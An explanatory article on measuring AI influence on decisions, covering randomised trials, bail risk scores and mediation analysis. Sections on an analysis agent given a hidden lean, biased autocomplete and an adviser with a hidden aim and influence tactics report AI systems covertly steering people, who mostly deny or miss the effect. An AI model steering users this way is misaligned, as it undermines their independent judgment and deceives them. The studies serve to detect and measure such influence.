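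The trial does not distinguish analysts who were convinced by the agent's case from those who went along because they had no strong view and saw no reason to object. The agent stated its position before the participant did in 77% of decisions, and KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. That looks more like going along, but people can be persuaded without saying so. In her next project, a persuaded analyst should defend the same option without the agent, while one who went along might choose differently.

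Going along with the agent may also be reasonable. Both options were defensible, an hour is not long, and the agent was useful in other ways. Reviewers who did not know which analyses had used the agent found serious flaws in method or code in 3 of the 50 done with it (6%), and in 6 of the 11 done by other recruits who chose to work without it (55%). The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it.

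This comparison is much weaker evidence than the coin flips, because the 11 non-users chose not to use the AI. They may have been less practised programmers, less interested in the task or more inclined to try an ambitious method. The sample is also tiny, so 6 out of 11 is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 83%. A gap this large is unlikely to be luck alone, but the comparison can't show how much of it the AI caused.

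Even if the AI did prevent errors, that would not contradict the finding about influence. An agent can write sound code for whichever measure of productivity it favours, so a reviewer looking for mistakes would pass the code whichever measure it used.

### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, participants explained in writing why they had chosen each option and rejected the other, without access to their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. No participant suspected that somebody had assigned the agent a side.

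Of the participants, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They also rated their confidence in it from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on it). Confidence averaged 71 among those who had followed all four of the agent's leans and 73 among those who had departed from at least one, so it was almost no use for identifying who had followed the agent throughout.

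These figures don't prove that the experts were unaware of the agent's influence. The survey asked why participants preferred one option to another, and somebody convinced by an argument would naturally answer with the argument, just as a scientist who learned a method from a colleague explains its merits without naming the colleague. Participants could leave the agent out of such an answer without denying that it had any effect.

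The ownership rating was about the recommendation, where the agent had the least direct influence. A participant could truthfully say she had applied the board's threshold herself, even if the agent had determined most of the choices behind her estimate.

The 77% also needs a comparison, because the arguments for standard statistical methods are well known and some participants would have given the same reasons without the agent's help. A fairer test would count how often people used the same arguments when they chose the same option without hearing the agent's case. The nearly verbatim passages are stronger evidence, because matching wording rarely arises by chance.

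A reader could not reconstruct the agent's role from the answers. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Even an analysis with no calculation errors can depend on choices its author barely considered.

No experiment of this kind can show that a particular analyst is wrong when she says she would have chosen yield per hectare anyway, and some participants who say this will be right. But of the 86 decisions in every 100 that matched the agent's lean, at most 14 would have been the same under the opposite lean. If everyone who followed the agent claimed to have been unaffected, at least 72 of the 86 claims would be wrong.

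Researchers can test people's claims that an AI didn't influence them, taken as a group, by asking whether it affected their choice and then measuring the gap among those who say it did not. Suppose the AI's lean is assigned at random and, among these people, 80% choose option A when the AI leans towards A and 30% choose it when the AI leans towards B. Their choices differ by 50 points depending on the lean, although they all say the AI had no effect. However, people answer the question after the AI has had its effect. If the lean changes who denies being influenced, the two groups of deniers may no longer be comparable.

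### Biased autocomplete

In two experiments published in *Science Advances*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues asked people more directly about the influence of writing assistants that suggest the next words of a text. Dolan (2026) describes their work and interviews Williams-Ceci in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. A second was shown suggestions of about 24 words while typing and could accept them by pressing tab. The suggestions came from a model instructed to favour testing. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Participants then reported their own opinions on testing, among unrelated questions that hid the study's purpose.

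On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the arguments alone probably don't explain the whole shift.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text. Williams-Ceci takes this as a sign that merely seeing suggestions may be enough to cause it. That is plausible, but these people chose to refuse every suggestion, so they may have differed from the unaided group to begin with.

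The second experiment had 1,097 participants and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The topic determined whether the AI's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative, so the lean was not randomised. The control group again wrote unaided. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had measured everyone's opinion weeks earlier, which made participants less likely to stick to a remembered answer. Participants who saw biased suggestions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while opinions in the control group did not move.

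Most people who saw the biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments. Unlike the analysts surveyed, they answered a question about influence itself. The randomised comparison shows that the assistant did change their opinions on average.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that telling people about the bias would help. They warned some participants before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in opinion. People may therefore know that a tool is biased and still fail to notice its effect on their own opinions, or fail to correct for it. The result does not rule out every kind of warning, and Williams-Ceci suggests that one might work better if it appeared alongside each biased suggestion.

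The experiments measured only short-term change and were not designed to identify its psychological cause. People may have adjusted their stated opinions to fit what they had written, inferred their opinions from their own essays, or found the AI's side easier to call to mind.

### When the advice is bad

Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested whether people notice when an AI adviser steers them towards a worse option, in an experiment with 233 people published in September 2026 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design. Participants rated four options before and after consulting an AI adviser, in financial decisions such as buying a fitness tracker or emotional ones such as handling a fight with a friend. The researchers designed one option to be the best. One adviser was neutral,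 another had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and a third had the same aim plus a set of established influence tactics.

The hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly 5 to 8. Odds can sound more dramatic than percentages, since multiplying the odds by 5 would raise a starting share of 20% to about 56%. The reported shifts reached 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones.

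| Adviser | Called helpful: financial decisions | Called helpful: emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden aim and influence tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The ratings were of some use. The adviser with influence tactics scored about 19 points lower than the neutral one on financial decisions and 12 points lower on emotional ones. But on emotional decisions, the adviser that had only a hidden aim scored almost the same as the neutral one. A company that monitored its product by asking users whether it had helped would see little wrong. Some users may also have had good reason for their answer, since an adviser can explain a problem well and still recommend a poor solution.

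Even before AI assistants, people did not always recognise or admit what had influenced their judgement. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents, who had an average of seven to nine years' experience, were swayed by these prices as much as undergraduates were. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgement.

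### Uses for self-reports

People's accounts can lead researchers to underestimate or overestimate an AI's influence. Writers in the autocomplete experiments denied an influence that was evident when the groups were compared. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, participants rated the AI highly, but donations did not differ. Researchers therefore cannot substitute denials of influence or favourable ratings for a comparison between randomised groups.

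Self-reports remain the natural way to study experiences, since only the participant can say whether she felt that the recommendation was hers, found the agent helpful or suspected it of taking sides. These experiences matter because an analyst who feels that a conclusion is her own may check it less, or defend it harder in front of a board. Written explanations can also suggest which arguments to test in a later experiment, and asking about suspicion can reveal whether participants guessed the study's purpose.

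Organisations often treat a professional's signature on a recommendation as evidence that she judged the matter independently. The expert-analyst trial gives a reason to doubt that evidence when an agent helped with the work, because sincere and confident people may leave the agent's role out of their explanations. KIberblick advises users to note which way they are inclined before they prompt the agent, and to record which alternatives it proposed and which they examined themselves. Noting a first view may not stop people from changing sides, since participants who had already stated a view switched in most of the cases where the agent disagreed. But it lets a colleague see that the decision changed and ask why.

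## How can a study tell whether the AI made decisions better?

Researchers can score advice directly when they know the right answer, and they can randomise which side the AI favours when no right answer exists. Bail decisions are harder to assess because a right answer may exist, but the decision often prevents researchers from observing it.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

In Dane County, Wisconsin, people under arrest soon appear before a court commissioner, whom the research papers call the judge. The judge can choose a signature bond, which lets the person go on a signed promise to return, or cash bail, which requires a deposit first. This section calls a signature bond "release", although some people with signature bonds stay in jail because another authority has asked for them, and some people given cash bail pay it and leave.

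If a judge releases someone without cash bail, court records eventually show whether police arrested that person again, but nobody learns what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it. The judge's choices therefore determine which cases show whether release was a mistake, which is known as the selective-labels problem.

The rate of new arrests among released people cannot alone show whether a risk score improved a judge's decisions, because it covers only the people the judge chose to release. A judge who became stricter after seeing the score could lower the rate while imposing needless bail on many harmless people, who would not be counted in it. Researchers without a randomised trial have tried to get round this problem with natural experiments, such as the chance assignment of cases to strict or lenient judges.

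### Showing the score in half the cases

Ben-Michael and colleagues solve part of the problem by randomising the advice and leaving the decision to the judge. In Dane County, the advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risk that a person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The assessment is a points formula based mainly on age and criminal record, not a modern AI system. For example, a pending charge at the time of arrest adds three points to the raw score for new crime. A second formula combines the ratings with local policy and recommends either a signature bond or cash bail.

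Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that a clerk issued the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which number was next, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into.

The design lets researchers compare three ways to decide. The judge decided the odd-numbered cases without the score and the even-numbered ones with it. The third way, following the score's recommendation in every case, is hypothetical because no group of cases was decided that way.

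Ben-Michael and colleagues need three main assumptions:

- *Blinding of the person judged.* Showing the score can affect an arrested person's behaviour only by changing the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told people they were high-risk and the news changed how they behaved.
- *Unconfounded assignment.* Whether the judge sees the score is unrelated to how the person would behave or what the judge would decide, once researchers account for the recorded facts of the case. Random assignment guarantees this.
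- *Overlap.* Every kind of case has some chance of landing in either group. In this trial the chance was one half.

They also assume that advice in one case does not affect the judge's decision in the next. They do not have to assume they know everything the judge knew. This is a considerable advantage because a judge may react to something said at the hearing that no dataset records.

Blinding is the weakest of the three here. According to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), defence lawyers could also see the score and might mention it to a client. The recommendation also covered supervision, such as regular check-ins. If the score led the judge to order closer supervision of released people, new arrests could fall even though the choice between release and cash bail had not improved.

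### Measuring a change in errors without seeing every error

Ben-Michael and colleagues call a decision correct if it matches what the person would do if released. Every case then falls into one of four groups:

- A true negative is a person whom the judge releases and who has no new arrest.
- A false negative is a person whom the judge releases and who has a new arrest.
- A false positive is a person who gets cash bail but would have had no new arrest if released.
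- A true positive is a person who gets cash bail and would have had a new arrest if released.

Researchers can count the true and false negatives, but they can't tell false positives from true positives, because the judge did not release the people in those two groups. So they can't calculate the judge's error rate, with or without the score.

They can still calculate how much the score changed it. Everyone who would have no new arrest if released is either a true negative or a false positive, depending on the judge's decision. Random assignment makes the share of such people the same in both groups of cases, apart from chance. If FP and TN are the shares of all cases that are false positives and true negatives, then:

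FP with the score + TN with the score = FP without the score + TN without the score

Change in FP = −(change in TN)

If the judge released three fewer harmless people per 100 cases, three more harmless people must have received cash bail. Researchers can therefore use the people whose outcomes they observed to work out the change in false positives.

To reach a verdict, they must also decide how bad one error is compared with the other. Let FN be the share of false negatives and c the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative. Then:

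Change in total cost = change in FN + c × change in FP = change in FN − c × change in TN

The table works through an invented example.

| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, new arrest (FN) | 10% | 8% | −2 points |
| Released, no new arrest (TN) | 60% | 57% | −3 points |
| Cash bail, would have had no new arrest (FP) | Unknown | Unknown | +3 points |
| Cash bail, would have had a new arrest (TP) | Unknown | Unknown | +2 points |

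If the two errors count equally, the error rate changes by −2 + 3 = +1 percentage point, so the score made decisions slightly worse. The error rate without the score could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, because anywhere from none to all of the 30% with cash bail could be false positives. The rate with the score is one point higher in every case.

The shortcut of comparing only released people would have led to the opposite conclusion. The share of them with a new arrest fell from 14.3% (10 of 70) to 12.3% (8 of 65), which looks like an improvement.

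Whether the score improved decisions also depends on c. The score changes total harm by −2 + 3c, which is zero when c is two-thirds. It is therefore an improvement for someone who thinks needless bail is half as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest, but not for someone who thinks the two are equally bad. The trial can't determine which value of c is right.

### What the score did in Dane County

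Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge's agreement with the recommendations rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), from about 70% to 75.5%.

The judge released about 75% of people both with and without the score, but seeing it changed which people were released. When the score recommended release, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the score and 11% after seeing it. When the score recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the score and 52% after seeing it. These shifts cancelled out in the overall release rate, so anyone who looked only at that rate would have concluded that the judge ignored the score.

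The judge's decisions did not become significantly more accurate. Counts that Imai and colleagues published from a slightly earlier version of the same data illustrate the formula. The judge released someone who was then arrested again in 211 of 943 cases without the score (22.4%) and 202 of 948 with it (21.3%). The judge released someone who had no new arrest in 494 cases without the score (52.4%) and 503 with it (53.1%). False negatives therefore fell by about 1.1 percentage points and false positives by about 0.7, so errors fell by just under 2 points in total.

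But the margin of error on that drop is about 7 points either way. If the score changed only 5.6 decisions in every 100, errors would have fallen by 5.6 points even if every change corrected a mistake, and a simple comparison of this size could have missed a drop that small. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for the recorded facts of each case, which can reduce the uncertainty, and describe their estimates as relatively precise. Still, their result is better read as showing no improvement large enough to detect than as proof that the score made no difference.

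They also call the results an illustration of the method, because the data were interim and covered about 40% of the cases in the trial. Danser and colleagues' summary covers the full trial, but it compares outcomes instead of counting classification errors. The score again moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people it rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people were arrested again when the score was available and 27% when it was not, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

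### Would the score have done better alone?

If the score's advice does not help the judge, a court might consider following the score without a judge. Researchers know what the score recommended in every case, so they can compare its recommendations with the judge's decisions. Where the two agree, following the score would lead to the same errors, so any difference in errors comes from the cases where they disagree.

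Without seeing the score, the judge disagreed with it in about 30 of every 100 cases. In 21 of them, the judge released someone for whom the score recommended cash bail. Researchers know how these people behaved after release. Suppose 7 of the 21 were arrested again. Following the score would then have avoided 7 false negatives and created 14 false positives, a net increase of 7 errors.

In the other 9 cases, the judge imposed cash bail and the score recommended release, so nobody knows how these people would have behaved if released. Following the score would remove 9 errors if none of them would have been arrested again, and add 9 if all of them would have been. The score alone would therefore make between 2 fewer and 16 more errors per 100 cases than the judge. These limits are called bounds, and no amount of extra data of the same kind would reduce them to a single number.

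The second group of cases can narrow the bounds. When the judge saw the score, 7.4% of cases combined cash bail with a recommendation to release, compared with 9.4% when the judge did not. The cases in the two groups differ only by chance, so researchers can use the extra outcomes in one group to learn about the other. If the two errors count equally, this narrows the gap between the bounds from about 19 points to 15 or less.

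Even wide bounds can settle the comparison for some values of c. In the illustration, the best case for the score is −7 + 14c − 9c, or 5c − 7. This is above zero whenever c exceeds 1.4, so anyone who considers a false positive at least 1.5 times as bad as a false negative should prefer the judge, whatever the 9 people would have done.

The results from the real data were similar. For new crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge alone preferable when a false positive is treated as at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio, the comparison was ambiguous. They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and did not find the score alone preferable at any of them. In an earlier version of the analysis, the threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime.

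The score alone did worse mainly because it was harsher and so produced more false positives. It was harsher partly because of where the county set the line between recommending release and cash bail. A more lenient line would produce fewer false positives from the same ratings, so the result is stronger evidence against this recommendation rule than against the information in the score.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked a language model, Llama 3, to decide each case from the inputs to the score. It too imposed more needless bail than the judge. But the judge had more information, including a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes details about the person's job and family. The researchers also told the model to weigh needless detention against the other risks, but not how much weight to give each. The test is therefore weak evidence of what a current model could do with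 the full file.

A court could also show the judge the score only in some cases. The best rule the researchers found would show it only when the ratings for missed court dates and new crime were fairly high and the score also flagged a risk of violence. They estimated that this would reduce errors by only about one point compared with never showing it.

### When a correct prediction does no good

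In all these verdicts, whether a decision is correct depends on only one potential outcome, which is what the person would do if released. Cash bail counts as correct for someone who would be arrested again after release, even if the same person would also be arrested again after cash bail. In that case the judge has predicted the behaviour correctly, but the decision has not prevented the new arrest.

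In Dane County, Danser and colleagues estimate that bail would stop only about 5% of arrested people from doing something they would do if released. The other 95% would behave the same way under either decision. The researchers suggest that this and the score's weak ability to tell high-risk people from low-risk ones are likely reasons new arrests did not fall, but they are not certain of either.

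If 5.6% of decisions changed, and bail could stop 5% of the people affected, the change would matter for about 3 people in every 1,000. Even these effects would partly cancel out, since some decisions became stricter and others more lenient. If bail itself has so little effect, a perfect risk score could not have reduced crime much.

Principal stratification addresses this by grouping people according to both potential outcomes. The groups are called principal strata.

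| Group | New arrest if released? | New arrest with cash bail? | "Correct" decision if only release counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | Release |
| Preventable | Yes | No | Cash bail |
| Risky | Yes | Yes | Cash bail, although it prevents nothing |
| Backlash | No | Yes | Release |

Imai and colleagues used this approach in their earlier analysis of the Dane County trial. Good advice should make the judge stricter in preventable cases and more lenient in safe ones. What it should do in risky cases depends on the downsides of holding people whose behaviour bail won't change.

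Each person gets only one decision, so no one can observe which group a person belongs to. Imai and colleagues therefore assume monotonicity, in addition to random assignment and the assumption that the score affects behaviour only through the bail decision. Monotonicity here means that cash bail never causes a new offence, so the backlash group is empty. This would be false if, for example, the financial strain of raising the money led someone to commit a crime.

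These assumptions are enough to show the direction of the score's effect in each group, but not its size. Suppose the score reduces new arrests from 28% to 27% of cases. Bail changes whether there is a new arrest only in preventable cases, so the judge must have become stricter with those people. If they make up 10% of all cases, the judge must have imposed cash bail on an extra 10% of them (1/10). If they make up 5%, the figure is 20% (1/5). We can't tell from the trial alone how many cases are preventable.

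To estimate the size, Imai and colleagues assume that the judge's decision is unrelated to how the person would behave, once they account for the recorded facts of the case and whether the judge saw the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid this assumption, which is doubtful in Dane County because the judge sometimes heard facts that the researchers had no record of, such as how long a person had lived in the area or whether they had a job there. If people with jobs are both more likely to get a signature bond and less likely to be arrested again, Imai and colleagues' estimates will be biased.

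Imai and colleagues tested how much this could matter by assuming that unrecorded influences on the judge's decision were correlated with unrecorded influences on the person's risk. The results changed little at correlations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, although the estimates for women became much less certain. A stronger correlation could still change the results.

For missed court dates, an estimated 67% of cases were safe, 13% were preventable by small or large cash bail, and 20% were risky. The 13% is well above the 5% in Danser and colleagues' later summary, which shows how uncertain the share of preventable cases is.

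The score had little overall effect on decisions about new crime or missed court dates in any group. Some results suggested that it made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk, and stricter towards men at higher risk of violent crime. If so, it helped the judge distinguish higher-risk men from lower-risk men, but didn't help the judge do this for women. The evidence is weak, since only 400 of the 1,891 people were women, but an average over everyone would have hidden the difference.

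### A second trial, in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of two potential outcomes to a trial of the same score in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first-arrest cases. Judges there made the first decision from a paper file, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the materials the judges saw. This makes it more plausible that the researchers have accounted for the reasons behind each decision. Judges can still differ from one another, as long as the differences are unrelated to how the arrested person would behave.

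The Utah judges were harsher than the score, while the Dane County judge was more lenient. The Utah judges imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the score, and in 46.1% when they did. The same kind of advice therefore raised the release rate in Utah, from 18.3% to 23.6%, but left it almost unchanged in Dane County.

The judges' harshness also means that researchers can observe what happens after release in far fewer cases. If the two errors are weighted equally, the bounds on how the score alone compares with the judges could be as much as 92 points apart before the researchers use the details of each case. A more useful answer requires stronger assumptions.

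Imai and colleagues allow for a backlash group in Utah, people whom bail would lead to commit a crime. They also let the value of a decision depend on what would have happened otherwise. Neither a safe person, who would not have been arrested again without cash bail, nor a preventable one, who would have been, has a new arrest under bail. But bail can count as worse for the safe person because it was needless.

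To calculate the average value of the decisions, the researchers must assume that the value of what happened and the value of what would have happened can be added together. The penalty for needless bail must then be the same whether or not the person is arrested again afterwards. Someone who thinks needless bail is worse when it drives a person to crime cannot make the penalty larger in those cases. The additive assumption lets the researchers compare the judges' decisions with and without the score even if they don't know how many people belong to each group.

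## How is an effect divided into direct and indirect parts?

In the halting example, the AI raised the share of analysts who halt the project by 29 percentage points, and any mixture of pathways could have produced that increase. In mediation analysis, researchers try to divide the effect by choosing one mediator. They call the part of the effect that runs through it indirect and the rest direct, so "direct" means only "not through this mediator". If the mediator is whether an analyst reads the project's source file, the direct part includes effects that run through new information, trust in the AI and the comfort of having something else to blame.

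Suppose the firm logs who reads the source file, which holds the cost records.

| | Share who read the file | Readers who halt | Non-readers who halt | All analysts who halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 80% | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| With the AI | 40% | 35% | 75% | 59% |

The last column is calculated from the others, as 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 50 = 30 without the AI and 0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 75 = 59 with it. The file is reassuring, so people who read it halt less often. Fewer people read it when they have the AI, which raises the halting rate. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that no hidden trait, such as caution, affects both reading and halting.

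### The definitions

When the analysis includes a mediator, each potential outcome depends on both the AI condition and the mediator. M(0) is whether an analyst would read the file without the AI, and M(1) is whether she would read it with the AI. Y(a, m) is the decision she would make if her AI condition were a and her reading were m, so Y(1, 0) is the decision she would make with the AI but without reading the file.

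One potential outcome can also go inside another. Y(1, M(0)) is the decision she would make with the AI if she read the file only when she would have read it without the AI. Nobody can observe this directly, because an analyst who has the AI reads as people with the AI do. Her ordinary potential outcomes are Y(1) = Y(1, M(1)) and Y(0) = Y(0, M(0)). The three main quantities are:

Controlled direct effect at m = average of Y(1, m) − average of Y(0, m)

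Natural direct effect = average of Y(1, M(0)) − average of Y(0, M(0))

Natural indirect effect = average of Y(1, M(1)) − average of Y(1, M(0))

The controlled direct effect is the AI's effect on the outcome when the mediator is fixed at the same value for everyone. The natural direct effect is the AI's effect on the outcome when each person's mediator stays at the value it would have had without the AI. The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the AI is present and each person's mediator moves from its no-AI value to its with-AI value. The two natural effects add up to the total effect because Y(1, M(0)), the outcome with the AI present and the mediator at its no-AI value, cancels.

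Richardson and Rotnitzky (2015), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace the controlled direct effect to a 1986 paper by Robins. The other two effects come from Robins and Greenland (1992), *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, which called them the "pure direct effect" and "total indirect effect". In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Judea Pearl kept the definition of the direct effect but renamed it "natural". His indirect effect differs slightly because it changes the mediator while the treatment stays absent: Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010), in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, wrote both versions in one notation and defined them without reference to any statistical model.

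### Two ways to divide 29 points

We calculate the average of Y(1, M(0)) by weighting the halting rates of analysts with the AI by the reading rate of analysts without it, which gives 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 75 = 43%. For the average of Y(0, M(1)), we weight the halting rates of analysts without the AI by the reading rate of analysts with it, which gives 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 50 = 40%.

| | AI absent | AI present |
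|---|---|---|
| Analysts read as they would without the AI | 30% | 43% |
| Analysts read as they would with the AI | 40% | 59% |

Moving across a row changes only the AI, which gives a direct effect, while moving down a column changes only reading, which gives an indirect effect. The 29-point rise from 30% to 59% can be correctly split in two ways, depending on which move comes first. Moving across and then down gives a natural direct effect of 43 − 30 = 13 points and a natural indirect effect of 59 − 43 = 16 points. Moving down and then across gives an indirect effect of 40 − 30 = 10 points and a direct effect of 59 − 40 = 19 points.

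The answers differ because the AI and reading interact, meaning the effect of each depends on the other. Reading the file lowers the halting rate by 25 points without the AI (from 50% to 25%) and by 40 points with it (from 75% to 35%). The AI cuts the share of readers by 40 percentage points, which raises halting by 0.4 × 25 = 10 points if the AI is otherwise absent and by 0.4 × 40 = 16 points if it is present. The 6-point difference, 0.4 × 15, is the part of the effect that occurs only because the AI both discourages reading and sways non-readers more than readers.

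The effect has three parts: 13 points without any change in reading, 10 points from the change in reading alone, and 6 points from the two together. The usual practice counts the 6 points as indirect, since they would disappear if the AI stopped affecting who reads the file. But a study that reports only "16 points indirect" doesn't show readers that it chose to include those 6 points.

In extreme cases, this choice determines whether the whole effect counts as direct or indirect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates a protein and then works with it to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the natural direct effect and Pearl's version of the indirect effect are both zero, even though the drug works. The whole cure counts as indirect if we measure the indirect effect with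 the drug present, but as direct if we instead measure the direct effect with the protein activated.

The controlled direct effects are simpler to calculate. The AI raises the halting rate by 35 − 25 = 10 points if everybody reads the file and by 75 − 50 = 25 points if nobody does. Pearl shows that in a simple case like this one, the natural direct effect is the average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by the share of people at each value of the mediator without the AI. Here it is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 25 = 13 points. Using the reading rates with the AI as weights instead gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 25 = 19 points, which is the direct effect in the other order.

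### Which number to use

Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive because it applies to a policy that fixes the mediator. He calls the natural effect descriptive because it measures how much of the effect was direct and how much came through the mediator when people keep their usual habits. The firm could use either, depending on whether it plans to fix the mediator or leave people's habits alone.

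| What the firm might do | Quantity | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Require every analyst to read the file | Controlled direct effect for readers | The AI's effect falls from 29 points to 10 |
| Remove the file and leave only the AI's message | Controlled direct effect for non-readers | The AI's effect falls from 29 points to 25 |
| Redesign the AI so that it no longer changes who reads the file | Natural direct and indirect effects | 13 points remain and 16 disappear |
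| Tell analysts that an AI has checked the file, but withhold its recommendation | Indirect effect with the AI absent | If they then read as little as they do with the AI, halting rises by 10 points, from 30% to 40% |

The first and third plans are easy to confuse because both deal with the AI's effect on reading, but the first raises reading to 100%, while the third restores it to 80%. Both assume that analysts who read the file because of the new policy would react to it as current readers do.

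In Pearl's example of the third kind of plan, a drug gives people headaches, so they take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. A manufacturer that wants to remove the side effect needs to know how well the drug would work if each patient took only the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. No single controlled effect measures this, because that amount varies from patient to patient.

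He finds the same idea in discrimination law. A US appeals court wrote in 1996 that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". This describes the natural direct effect of race on the employer's action, with the employee's qualifications as the mediator.

All of these definitions need a mediator that somebody could, in principle, set to a given value. Richardson and Rotnitzky point out that without a clear intervention on the mediator, expressions like Y(1, m) have no definite meaning. Reading a file meets this requirement. Trust in the AI may not, because it is hard to say what it would mean to set an analyst's trust to 4 out of 5 and change nothing else about her.

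### The product of coefficients

Social scientists were dividing effects long before these definitions existed, and many still use the older method. It fits two straight-line equations:

Reading = constant + a × AI

Halting = constant + c × AI + b × reading

The indirect effect is a × b and the direct effect is c. Another method is to estimate the effect of the AI twice, with and without the mediator in the equation, and take the difference as the indirect effect. In linear models the two methods give identical answers.

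In the halting example, a is −0.40, because the AI cuts the share of readers from 80% to 40%. But b must be a single number, even though reading lowers the halting rate by 25 points without the AI and by 40 points with it. With 500 analysts in each group, least squares gives a b of −34 points. This is closer to −40 than to −25 because readers and non-readers are more evenly balanced among analysts with the AI. The indirect effect is then −0.40 × −34 = 13.6 points, and the direct effect is 15.4 points. Both figures differ from those in the two divisions above.

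According to Imai, Keele and Tingley, the method is valid only if the relationships are linear, the treatment and the mediator do not interact, and an assumption called sequential ignorability holds. That assumption rules out hidden common causes of the mediator and the outcome. If reading lowered the halting rate by 25 points in both groups, the indirect effect would be 10 points by every method and in either order. For the same reason, the older literature on linear models did not need to distinguish controlled from natural direct effects.

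Researchers can easily allow for interaction by adding a term d × AI × reading to the second equation. The indirect effect is then a × b with the AI absent and a × (b + d) with it present. In the example, b is −25 and d is −15, so the indirect effects are again 10 and 16. Yes-or-no outcomes are harder to handle if researchers model them with logistic regression, because a × b no longer equals the indirect effect. For such cases, Imai, Keele and Tingley use simulation, drawing a value of the mediator from the model for one condition and then predicting the outcome under the other.

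The linear methods have been applied to an experiment in which 1,801 unemployed people either attended job-search workshops or received a booklet. The mediator was confidence in looking for work, and the outcome was depression on a scale from 1 to 5. Without an interaction, the indirect effect was −0.016 points. With one, it was −0.014 for people who attended the workshops and −0.021 for people who did not. The order of subtraction hardly mattered in this experiment, but the researchers had to include the interaction to find that out.

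### A field experiment on how people work with AI

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) divided an effect this way in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, a study of 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. All the employees had Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, so the experiment compared different ways of using AI rather than working with and without it. The researchers all worked for Microsoft.

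In Task A, 194 pairs of colleagues had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs worked however they liked, and the other half had to follow a protocol in which they met by video, discussed the plan, and had Copilot write a first draft from the transcript. GPT-4o-mini then marked each plan out of 22.

Pairs who followed their own methods averaged 15.63 points, and pairs assigned to the protocol averaged 10.68, a total effect of −4.96 points (the averages are rounded). The protocol pairs also wrote less, averaging 454 words compared with 740. Since the AI marker tended to give longer documents higher scores, Farach and colleagues wanted to know how much of the gap in scores was due to the difference in length.

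| Part of the effect on Task A | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, through word count | −1.61 | −2.59 to −0.80 |
| Direct, by every other route | −3.34 | −4.95 to −1.72 |
| Total | −4.96 | −6.74 to −3.33 |

They concluded that the marker's sensitivity to length explained about a third of the difference in scores, and that the remaining scores were still substantially lower. The direct effect equals the figure they got by adding word count to a regression, as expected in a linear model with no interaction. They report one indirect effect, not one for each condition, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether the order of subtraction matters.

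It is also unclear what the indirect part means. A short plan may lose points because the AI marker gives long documents higher scores or because the plan leaves out details that earn points, and the −1.61 includes both. The marking scheme gave separate half-points for describing an opportunity, naming a specific system or person, detailing the impact and judging feasibility, for up to three opportunities, and it treated risks similarly. Human markers, who did not know which pairs had followed the protocol, ranked the Task A plans in much the same order as the AI did (a correlation of 0.79), which suggests that the scores did not just measure length.

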